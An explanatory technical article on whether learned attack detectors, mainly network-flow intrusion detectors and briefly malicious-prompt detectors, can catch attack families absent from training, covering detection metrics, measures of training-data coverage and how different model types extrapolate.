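# Interpolation, extrapolation and the detection of unknown attacks by learned systems

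## What an attack detector learns and what makes an attack unknown

An attack detector is a program that monitors activity on a computer system, such as network traffic or the text people send to a language model, and raises an alarm when the activity looks hostile. Older detectors rely on signatures, which are patterns that an analyst writes down after studying an attack, so they detect only attacks similar to those already studied. A learned detector instead uses a statistical model fitted to examples, in the hope that it will also detect attacks unlike those examples. Whether it does is a question about interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation is prediction for an input that lies among the training examples, and extrapolation is prediction for an input outside the region they cover. There are several ways to measure whether an input is outside that region.

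### One connection, from packets to alarm

Many network detectors work on flows rather than packets. A flow is a one-line summary of an exchange between two machines, such as a laptop connecting to a web server, fetching a page and closing the connection. Much of the research uses flows from CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of staged traffic from five days in July 2017. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page, the institute imitated the web, mail and file-transfer habits of 25 users, ran attacks such as password guessing and denial of service alongside them, and converted the recording into labelled flows with CICFlowMeter.

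Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used a corrected release of this dataset and a pipeline typical enough to serve as an example. The laptop's connection is represented by 82 features, including the number of packets sent each way, their sizes, the lengths of the gaps between them and the protocol flags they carried. Zaro deleted addresses, port numbers and timestamps, since a model could use them to memorise which machines attacked and when. The model turns the 82 numbers into a single score, where higher means more attack-like, and the system compares that score with a threshold. Zaro set the threshold by scoring 20,000 harmless flows that were not used to fit the model and taking the 99th percentile, which only 200 of them exceed. If the laptop's flow scores above the threshold, the system raises an alarm. If it scores below, there is no alarm and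 probably nobody examines the flow.

A detector of malicious prompts has the same parts. Its features are usually learned by a language model, which converts the text into hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a name. Anomaly detectors also use a score and a threshold, but they are trained only on harmless activity, and their score measures how far an input departs from it.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

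Ten invented flows are enough to define the usual measures. Five are attacks and five are harmless, and the threshold stands at 0.80.

| Flow | What it was | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | 0.97 | Yes |
| 2 | Attack | 0.91 | Yes |
| 3 | Harmless | 0.84 | Yes |
| 4 | Attack | 0.72 | No |
| 5 | Attack | 0.60 | No |
| 6 | Harmless | 0.41 | No |
| 7 | Attack | 0.38 | No |
| 8 | Harmless | 0.22 | No |
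| 9 | Harmless | 0.10 | No |
| 10 | Harmless | 0.04 | No |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 2 of 5, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, here 1 of 5, or 20%. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.50, the detection rate doubles to 80% and the false-positive rate stays at 20%. At 0.30, the detector catches every attack but also raises an alarm on 40% of the harmless flows.

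AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counting one half. The five attacks and five harmless flows in the table form 25 pairs. Flows 1 and 2 each outscore all five harmless flows, flows 4 and 5 each outscore four, and flow 7 outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

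AUROC can fall far below 0.5. *DeepWeave* (2026) reports that Kitsune, an existing anomaly detector, had an AUROC of 0.045 for password guessing against file-transfer servers in CIC-IDS2017 traffic. This means a random attack flow scored higher than a random harmless one less than one time in twenty. Reversing the scores would correct this, but only after learning that the attack exists and that the detector scores it lower than harmless traffic.

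### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Training adjusts a model until it gives high scores to the attacks in the training examples and low scores to the harmless flows. Inputs very close to those examples mostly get similar scores. The examples don't determine the scores of other inputs, but the model still returns a score for each one.

Suppose a detector uses one feature, with values between 1 and 3 in the harmless examples and between 7 and 9 in the attacks. A rule that raises an alarm above 5 and a rule that raises one only between 5 and 10 both classify every example correctly. If an attack then arrives with the value 14, the first rule catches it and the second misses it. Checking the rules against the original examples could not have shown which to prefer. Which one the detector learns depends on the form of the model and on accidents of fitting.

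Zaro's experiment follows the same pattern with 82 features. Two of the four detectors are built from decision trees. The random forest averages the votes of many trees, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct the errors so far. The other two are neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer adapted to tables. All four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families present in training, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Zaro then retrained them, leaving out one family at a time, and measured how many of the missing family's attacks they caught. Averaged over six families, the random forest caught 76.2%, XGBoost 40.2%, the convolutional network 25.8% and the transformer 22.8%. When denial-of-service attacks were left out, the tree models still caught 98 to 99% of them, while the neural networks caught about 4%.

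The same model can also vary in how well it detects an unknown attack from one training run to another. Zaro ran each configuration under five random seeds, which change the sample of training flows and the starting state of the model. The random forest, trained without any examples of the port scan family, caught more than 80% of port scans under two seeds and about a quarter under the other three.

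*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also found a large difference between two models. It tested how well they ranked botnet and infiltration flows, both absent from training, against harmless ones. LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost, reached an AUROC of 0.755, while a random forest trained on the same data reached 0.431, which is worse than chance. There were only 159 attack flows, so the exact values deserve little weight. Neither model raised an alarm on any of the attack flows, which suggests that a detector can have a fair AUROC and still be useless.

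*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) rightly argues that a detector can meet unknown inputs even if it has only two possible answers, attack or harmless, and was trained on examples of both. The two labels cover all possible inputs, but the training examples leave regions of feature space empty, and new inputs still turn up there. Harmless inputs can fall in these regions too. A software update or a new branch office can produce flows unlike any harmless example, and the model's score for those flows is just as arbitrary.

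### Four meanings of "new"

Whether an attack falls into one of these open regions depends on what is new about it, and the detection literature uses "new" in at least four senses.

The mildest kind of unknown attack is an altered copy of a known one, with some of its measurable details changed. Zaro altered known attacks in several ways, at most roughly doubling a typical feature, and each detector's worst detection rate was between 90.9% and 99.7%. Much larger changes did lower the neural networks' detection rates, to below 20% for the convolutional network. Many of the altered flows were arithmetically impossible, for instance because bytes per second no longer equalled bytes divided by duration. Zaro therefore repeated most of the tests with such identities enforced, and the results hardly changed. Zaro had originally planned to use altered copies as a substitute for unseen attacks, and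 left-out families only to check that the substitute worked. The check showed that it did not, and the paper became about that failure.

A family left out of training is new in a stronger sense. An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, and an unknown attack is one whose family is absent from the detector's training data. Whether an attack is unknown therefore depends on the training data. Port scanning is decades old, but it is unknown to a detector trained without examples of it. Traffic from an unknown family can still resemble traffic in the training data. All four of Zaro's detectors caught all or very nearly all distributed denial-of-service flows when that family was left out, plausibly because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which resemble them.

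"Zero-day" properly describes the novelty of the flaw an attack exploits, and what the attacker does with that flaw may be entirely familiar. The glossary entry *zero day attack*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware or software vulnerability. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's threat analysts (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) instead count a vulnerability as a zero-day if someone exploited it before a patch was publicly available.

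In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) argue that this is the normal case. They assembled 937 records of zero-day vulnerabilities from two public databases and their own collection of 42 incidents, and for the 42 they traced where the novelty lay. Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The flaw had been in the library for more than eight years before its disclosure in 2021. It gave attackers a new way in, but running code remotely is among their oldest aims.

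Their evidence is uneven. Every record involves an undisclosed vulnerability almost by definition, because the two databases include nothing else. The claim about familiar behaviour rests mainly on the 42 incidents, though Google's figures are consistent with it. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, which attackers used most often to run code remotely and next most often to gain higher privileges. Zero-days do not explain the recent growth in exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attributed the rise to rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

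A detector can catch a zero-day attack by interpolation if the attack produces flows much like the training examples, but it must extrapolate to catch an old attack that the training data lack. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that many zero-day attacks look statistically normal, so no measure of unusual behaviour would detect them. They studied vulnerability records, not traffic, so how often this happens remains an open question.

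Many detection papers nevertheless use "zero-day" in the second sense. *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Metric Learning Autoencoders* (Nandakumar, Schiller and colleagues, 2022) defines a zero-day threat as any novel tactic, technique or procedure used with malicious intent, and tests for it by leaving out one class of attack at a time. The 92% detection rate for one of those classes, network scanning, measures how well the system detects a family missing from training, not whether it can detect attacks on undisclosed vulnerabilities. Zaro's title uses the word the same way.

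The fourth sense is an attack of a kind that nobody on the defending side has thought of.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Known unknowns are attack families that the defender knows are missing from the training data. The defender can collect examples of one and measure how well the detector handles them. Unknown unknowns are kinds of attack that the defender has not thought of and so cannot include in a test.

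Machine-learning papers differ on what separates a known unknown from an unknown unknown. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) bases the distinction on the model's confidence. A known unknown is an unfamiliar input on which the model is unsure, and an unknown unknown is one on which it is generally confident and wrong. *Deep Learning and Open Set Malware Classification* (2020) bases it on the training data. Known unknown classes have labelled negative examples in the training set, while unknown unknown classes have no examples or descriptive information.

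Under the malware survey's scheme, the port scans that Zaro left out of training are unknown unknowns, even though Zaro had 2,309 of them ready for each test. Somebody has already recorded, named and labelled any family that a tester leaves out. Results on such families therefore don't by themselves show how a detector would handle attacks that nobody has imagined, however large the test set is.

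### An attacker picks the input

Data also change without any attacker's involvement. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier flows and tested them on later ones, the false-positive rate was 1.4 to 1.6%, against a target of 1%, because the later harmless traffic differed somewhat from the earlier. This kind of drift is no more likely to affect a detector's weak spots than anything else. But an attacker can look for those spots and keep using whatever gets through, so a detector's average performance on a tester's sample may not reflect its performance against the attacks it actually receives.

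An attacker can't always control everything a detector measures. Zaro treated 42 of the 82 features as open to manipulation, reasoning that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine responds. A prompt detector has less of this protection because the attacker may have written the entire input.

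## Deciding whether a new input lies inside the training data

A defender looking for regions that the training examples don't cover must first define coverage. Researchers use at least four measures: the convex hull of the training examples, the distance to the nearest of them, the estimated density of the training distribution, and position on a learned low-dimensional surface. These can give opposite answers for the same input. A long dispute over whether machine-learning models ever interpolate arises largely because each side has a different measure in mind.

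### Four measures on a clock face

Suppose a detector records the time of each connection as a point on the rim of a 24-hour clock face, so that 23:59 is close to 00:01. The training data contain 24 connections, one at each full hour. The detector then receives two new inputs. The first is an ordinary connection at 12:30. The second is a faulty record in which a program averaged the points for noon and midnight, which put it at the centre of the dial, where it doesn't correspond to any time of day.

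The convex hull of the training points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points, here a polygon with 24 sides. A point x is in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if there are non-negative weights λ₁, …, λ_N that add up to 1, with x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_Nx_N. Computing the whole hull is impractical with many features, but checking one point is much easier. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, use linear programming to search for suitable weights. If there are none, the point is outside. The centre of the dial is inside because it is the midpoint between noon and midnight. The connection at 12:30 is outside because it lies on the rim, which bulges slightly beyond the polygon's straight edge.

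Distance to the nearest training example reverses both answers. The 12:30 connection is 0.13 radii from its nearest neighbour, while the centre is a full radius from all 24. But distance depends on the units. If another feature counts bytes and runs into the millions, it will outweigh the time of day unless someone rescales it. Rescaling doesn't affect hull membership, because stretching an axis moves the hull and the new point together. Distance to a single neighbour also has the problem that one unusual training example makes everything around it look familiar, so the distance to the fifth or tenth nearest example is more reliable.

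Estimated density measures how often the training distribution produces inputs in a given neighbourhood, so it can distinguish an isolated example from one with many others nearby. Estimating it takes a great deal of data. If a window around some flow covers 30% of all flows on each of ten independent features, it covers 0.3¹⁰ of them, or about 0.0006%, on all ten together. That is less than one flow in a training set of 121,000. If the features are strongly correlated, the share shrinks much more slowly as features are added.

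The last measure relies on the fact that features rarely vary freely. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) gives the example of the positions of all mobile phones, which have three coordinates but lie on the Earth's curved, two-dimensional surface. The clock's rim is a one-dimensional case. A model can learn such a surface from data. One common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. These numbers give a position along the surface, and the rebuilding error indicates how far the input is from it.

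| Measure | Connection at 12:30 | Centre of the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Outside, by 0.009 radii | Inside |
| Distance to nearest example | 0.13 radii | 1 radius |
| Estimated density | High | Near zero |
| Learned surface | On it, between two examples | Off it, by 1 radius |

Ord also distinguishes two ways of leaving the hull. If the weights in the formula above may be negative, the weighted sums can reach past the training points, but only in directions along which those points already differ. Ord reserves "extrapolation" for points that such sums can reach and calls everything beyond them "hyperpolation". For a detector, an example of hyperpolation could be a protocol flag that no training flow carried. The training examples don't show whether such a flag indicates an attack. Before training, Zaro removed features that never varied, and a detector built that way would not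 register the flag. A simple rule that reports values absent from the training data would cover this case.

A model is in the "interpolation regime", a common phrase in papers on neural networks, when its training error is zero and its fitted curve therefore passes through every training example. The phrase is unrelated to these measures because it describes the model's fit to its training data, not where new inputs lie.

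### The argument that high-dimensional learning is always extrapolation

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say that a model interpolates when a new input is inside the convex hull of the training data or on its boundary, and extrapolates otherwise. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation almost never happens for a dataset of realistic size. Since working image classifiers still do well on new images, they conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will do.

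With one feature, a new value is outside the convex hull of the training data only if it is smaller or larger than all N training values. If the new value comes from the same source as the training data, the chance of that is 2/(N + 1). With many features, a point is outside if it lies farther than every training point in at least one direction. These directions include combinations of features as well as the individual features, so there are many more ways for a point to be outside.

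Balestriero and colleagues support the argument with a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. The theorem concerns N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, when d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of those points tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. This threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions (2¹⁰/20), about 671,000 for 50 dimensions (2²⁵/50) and about 1.1 × 10¹³ for 100 dimensions (2⁵⁰/100).

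Only the first half of that statement is right. The hull of 51 points cannot come close to filling a 20-dimensional ball. A proof in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (Sidorov, 2018) uses the fact that the hull of N points in a ball takes up at most N/2^d of the ball's volume, which for 51 points in 20 dimensions is 0.005%. The threshold applies to a different question, whether any of the N points falls inside the hull of the others. Each point has a chance of at most about N/2^d, so the total chance is at most about N²/2^d, which stays small until N approaches 2^(d/2). A new input is a single point, so its chance of falling inside the hull is at most about N/2^d and stays small until N approaches 2^d.

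The true thresholds for a new input to fall inside the hull are far higher. According to results quoted in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020), the hull of uniform data needs about 2.14^d points to fill most of a cube and roughly d^(d/2) to fill most of a ball.

| Dimensions | 2^(d/2)/d | Cube, 2.14^d | Ball, d^(d/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 4 million | 10¹³ |
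| 50 | 671,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁴² |
| 82 | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10⁷⁸ |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 10³³ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

These are limits for large d, so the entries are accurate only as orders of magnitude. Even so, the error in the theorem makes Balestriero and colleagues' argument look weaker than it is. Their argument also doesn't depend on balls and cubes, since *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that several other kinds of distribution need exponentially many points too.

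### Which dimension counts

Real data have far fewer degrees of freedom than features, but this does not necessarily reduce the number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data, which Balestriero and colleagues write as d*. In their simulations, they placed a four-dimensional Gaussian cloud in spaces of more and more dimensions, and the number of training points needed did not change. When they sampled instead from a one-dimensional curve that bends through all the available dimensions, the number grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ruis, in a post also called *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, explains that if a curve runs through enough random points, those points almost surely span the entire space. The rim of the clock is a simple example.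 One number gives the time, but the rim spans a plane, and no number of training examples will put a new time inside the hull.

For real data, they used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They ran each image through ResNet18, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, and took the 512 numbers it computes internally. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. They repeated the test with random projections, where each number is a random weighted sum of the pixels.

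| Share of test images inside the hull | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| MNIST, random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR, random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet, random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |

An image inside the hull in all 512 dimensions would also be inside it in any 30 of them, so the shares for the full representation cannot be higher than those for 30 dimensions. But the decline is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. More than a fifth of the ImageNet test images were still inside the hull at 30 dimensions under random projection, and the 14% for MNIST has a spread of 12 percentage points either way.

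### A detector with 82 features

Zaro's detectors used 82 features and were trained on about 121,000 flows. With d = 82, the threshold 2^(d/2)/d is about 2.7 × 10¹⁰, more than 200,000 times the number of training flows. If flows were uniform in a ball, the chance of a new flow falling inside the hull would be at most 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ by Sidorov's bound. Under that assumption, even the familiar attacks would lie outside the hull, yet the detectors caught at least 99.9% of them.

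Unlike points drawn uniformly from a ball, network flows have many features that are zero most of the time and many that rise and fall together. Such correlations lower the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably, and it may be well below 82. This makes distances and densities easier to work with, but it makes much less difference to the hull. If one feature is exactly the sum of two others, the data lie in a flat space with one fewer dimension, and a new point is more likely to fall inside the hull. But if two features are only close to proportional, the data form a thin, slanted cloud that still has its full number of dimensions. Stretching the cloud until it is round would not change which points are inside the hull, so for Gaussian data, a correlation short of exact redundancy does not affect how likely a new point is to fall inside.

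Barbiero and colleagues found that, across 109 public datasets, the more redundant a dataset's features were, the smaller the share of test points inside the convex hull of the training data, with a correlation of −0.81. They estimated redundancy from the number of principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, needed to explain 90% of the variance. However, the share inside the hull was larger when features within a class were more strongly correlated, and the datasets ranged from 2 to 3,758 features, so the cause is hard to isolate.

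Yes-or-no features make the hull test even stricter. If every feature is yes-or-no, each possible input is a corner of a cube, and no corner is a weighted average of the others. Any new combination of values is therefore outside the hull, even if it differs from thousands of training examples in only one feature.

Zaro did not test hull membership, so the share of familiar attacks outside the hull is unknown. However, Zaro split the data at random, flow by flow, so flows from the same attack session, with almost identical statistics, ended up in both the training and test sets. Many familiar attacks in the test set therefore closely resembled a training flow, whether they were inside or outside the hull.

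Zaro also blended pairs of test flows from two different attack families, each contributing between 30% and 70%. Apart from some rounding, each blend lies on a straight line between two known kinds of attack. The detectors caught a smaller share of the blends than of the original flows. The random forest caught 94.8% of the blends, XGBoost 93.4%, the convolutional network 90.8% and the transformer 70.6%. A blend may not correspond to any attack that someone could carry out, so these figures don't indicate real detection rates. They suggest that a model's scores can be unreliable in the gap between two groups of examples, even though that gap is inside the hull.

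### Replies from distance and from the learned surface

Before Balestriero and colleagues, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the hull of the training images. The CIFAR-10 test images were also outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer near the end of a trained network. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart and the hull is 13,621 units across. Randomly shuffling the pixels moved the images orders of magnitude farther from the hull. Distance to the hull therefore easily separates a photograph of a cat from scrambled pixels, which a yes-or-no hull test cannot do. Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation, within the scope of what the model learned, from extrapolation beyond that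 scope.

Barbiero and colleagues found that models did only modestly worse outside the hull than inside it, which suggests that leaving the hull is not in itself what makes them fail. On their 109 datasets, they measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct (averaged here over all classes). Logistic regression scored 0.82 inside the hull and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82. The random forest therefore did as well outside as logistic regression did inside. Performance outside was also harder to predict from a dataset's general characteristics. All these test points came from the same sources as the training data, so the results don't show how much performance would drop on an attack family that is missing from training.

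Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, challenges Balestriero and colleagues more directly, arguing that they looked for the hull in the wrong space. The networks classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and each had 128 units in its last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder to compress the activity of those units into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct it, then fed the reconstruction back into the classifier to see whether accuracy held up. Eight numbers were enough to maintain accuracy, and sometimes four, with more accurate networks needing fewer. In these compressed spaces, nearly all test images were inside the hull at up to eight dimensions, and about half were inside at 16.

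This doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, because the hull changes when curved coordinates replace flat ones. In the same way, 12:30 is outside the polygon on the clock face but lies between 12:00 and 13:00 on a timeline. One weakness of the result is that tens of thousands of examples will cover most of a four-dimensional space almost regardless of what they represent. An autoencoder also assigns a position to every input, so an unknown attack could land inside the hull of the inner space because the features that made it unusual were lost in compression. Its position alone wouldn't reveal this, though the error in rebuilding the input might.

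Bonnasse-Gahot gives a different reason to doubt that hull membership is a useful test. At 16 dimensions, about half the test images were inside the hull and half outside, so hull membership could be compared with distance as a predictor of a correct answer. In a regression that included both, distance to the nearest training example was the main predictor. Networks usually classified images close to the training data correctly, even outside the hull, and made more errors on distant images, even inside it. The effect of hull membership was not reliable across networks and datasets. One type of network, which did poorly on CIFAR-10, did not fit this pattern under some measures of distance.

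These findings fit a view that François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, has defended for years. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep-learning models as curves fitted to large datasets, which are fixed once training ends and adapt poorly to novelty. According to the summary of its chapter "Fundamentals of machine learning" by the publisher, Manning, such models work because real data concentrate on low-dimensional surfaces. Training approximates these surfaces well enough for the model to interpolate between the examples on them. Chollet calls this ability local generalization. Accuracy doesn't drop suddenly at the edge of the hull, and a point inside the hull can still be too far from any example for the model to handle.

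On this view, the dispute with Balestriero and colleagues is mostly about terminology. They agree that the hull is a bad predictor of performance, and they call for a geometrical definition of interpolation that predicts it better. Chollet and Bonnasse-Gahot offer one. The view also requires the training examples to cover the surface densely. This condition matters a great deal for detection, because an unknown attack may fall on a part of the surface without training examples or off the surface altogether.

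### Which measure helps a defender

With three or four features and thousands of examples, the convex hull of the training data is a reasonable boundary. Engineers use it in optimisation to keep a search from relying on a learned formula outside the region its data cover. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes the hull as possibly too conservative in high dimensions and presents an enlarged hull as an alternative. For a detector with 82 features, or a prompt detector with hundreds, hull membership is close to useless for predicting mistakes, because nearly every new input falls outside the hull, including those the detector classifies correctly.

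Distance to the nearest few training examples is the best general choice. It doesn't require estimating the entire distribution, an analyst can inspect the neighbours, and the evidence that it tracks errors is more direct than for other methods, although that evidence comes from image classifiers. The distance means little by itself, so a defender can set aside some familiar inputs, measure how far each is from the training data, and see where a new input falls in that range. An input farther away than 99% of them is unfamiliar in a way that a convex hull test doesn't measure. The features should be on comparable scales. The examples set aside should come from different sessions or days than the training data, because near-duplicates would make the normal range too narrow, and harmless traffic from next week would then look unfamiliar.

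Density is also worth estimating if the features are few or the learned representation is compact, and reconstruction error can reveal inputs that lie off the surface formed by the training data. A two-dimensional plot of the data cannot replace any of these measures. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular plotting methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the convex hull of the others, but the plots made corners look surrounded.

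A short distance doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because all four measures place an attack that closely resembles ordinary traffic well inside the training data. Nor does distance alone determine what the detector will do with an input far from the training data. The denial-of-service flows that Zaro left out of training were equally far from the remaining examples for every model that used the same features and scaling, yet only the tree models caught most of them. A defender can use distance to identify scores that have little support in the data, but the score itself depends on how the model extends its fit beyond the examples.

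## Predicting what a model says about inputs outside its data

A detector scores an input the same way whether or not its training data contain anything similar. Far from the training examples, the score depends mostly on the model's form, such as whether it consists of sloping pieces, flat pieces or curves that level off. Someone who knows the form can therefore often predict the score for a distant input, but not whether that score will be correct.

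### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero. For all inputs that switch on the same units, the whole network computes one linear formula, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

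A network with N units has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so it divides the feature space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula. The boundaries are flat and the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. Training moves the boundaries to where the function must bend to fit the examples. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks of 12 ReLUs to the curve y = x² between −3 and 3. Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly improved the position of the bends. Outside the range from −3 to 3 there were no examples to fit, so the last piece on each side continued in a straight line.

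With many features, we can follow a ray, a straight line that runs outwards from the origin. If the features are standardised, the origin is the average training example. A ray that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, and the number of regions is finite, so the ray eventually stays in one region. From there, every score changes at a constant rate along the ray. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

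Their proof doesn't show how far out the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that bends usually make little difference beyond the edge of the data. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions, and straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range accounted for more than 99% of the variance. For infinitely wide networks with two layers, they also proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. These networks were trained to predict quantities by minimising squared error. Most detectors are trained to classify, so they may approach a straight line at a different rate, but the straight line follows from the architecture.

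### From a straight line to near-certainty

A classifier usually has one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Suppose a detector's training examples along some ray end at t = 3, and beyond it the "harmless" score is 0.8t + 1 and the "attack" score is 0.3t + 2. The difference is 0.5t − 1, so the probability of "harmless" is 1/(1 + e^(1 − 0.5t)).

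| Distance t | "Harmless" score | "Attack" score | Probability of "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 0.9999 |

The detector assigns an attack probability of about 0.0001 to an input at t = 20, even though no training example lies nearby. An attack there would not raise an alarm at any ordinary threshold. This extreme probability comes entirely from the difference between the two slopes, which training fitted to examples much closer to the origin.

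According to a theorem by Hein and colleagues, the probability of one class also tends to 1 in almost every other direction, unless two classes have exactly the same slopes in the outermost region, which they consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all scores by a constant, which only moves the problem farther out. If both scores in the example are halved, the probability reaches 0.9999 at t = 38 instead of t = 20.

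The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, but byte counts and durations can reach many times their largest training value. Clipping each feature to its training range would prevent runaway scores, but it would also make a flow slightly above the range indistinguishable from one a thousand times larger.

Other kinds of model lack this tendency. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps that are centred on the training examples and fade with distance. Far from every example, all scores are close to zero, so the model gives all classes about the same probability. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance required. With two classes, bumps of the form e^(−r²) at distance r, and weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, the model gives each class a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 for any input more than 2.5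 units from every example.

### Decision trees stay constant

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual features until it reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed value. The scikit-learn documentation page *Decision Trees* explains that predictions are therefore constant across inputs that reach the same leaf, and that trees are "not good at extrapolation". Once a feature exceeds the highest threshold the tree tests for it, increasing it further does not change the prediction. Random forests and boosted trees behave the same way because they average or add up these fixed values.

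In the earlier example with one feature, the harmless inputs had values from 1 to 3 and the attacks from 7 to 9. A tree that splits at 5 gives inputs of 14 and 14 million the same score as the known attacks. But it gives an attack with a value of 0.5 the same score as the harmless examples. If the leaf for values below 5 contains only harmless examples, the tree estimates a 100% probability that this attack is harmless, so a tree can be as confident as a ReLU network.

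A constant prediction can be better or worse than a continued trend. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating demand of buildings with glazing levels up to 25%, then tested them at 40%. The observed average was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. A group of neural networks continued the trend to 24.5, while a Gaussian process, which returns to an average value away from its data, fell back to 21.9.

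Extending the trend gave better predictions for these buildings, but not across all seven datasets. Under the largest shifts, three tree-based methods had the smallest average errors, about 18 to 19% of the target's range, and two neural methods had the largest, at 36% and 39%. An extended trend can go in the wrong direction, and its error can then grow with distance from the data.

### Smooth networks and normalisation

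The output of a sigmoid or tanh unit follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the output of a single-input network of such units converges exponentially to a constant in each direction as the input moves away from the training data. The constant need not resemble anything in that data. When Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to x² between −3 and 3, where x² never exceeds 9, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

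GELU units, common in the transformer networks behind many language models, are smooth but don't have this limit. Each is nearly flat on one side and nearly straight on the other. Rocha and colleagues fitted a GELU network with 64 units to the same curve. Of these units, 34 grew to the right and 30 to the left, so the network's output grew on both sides. It was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value is 40,000 at both points. In a wider test, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew on both sides. Far from the data, a GELU network therefore usually behaves like a ReLU network.

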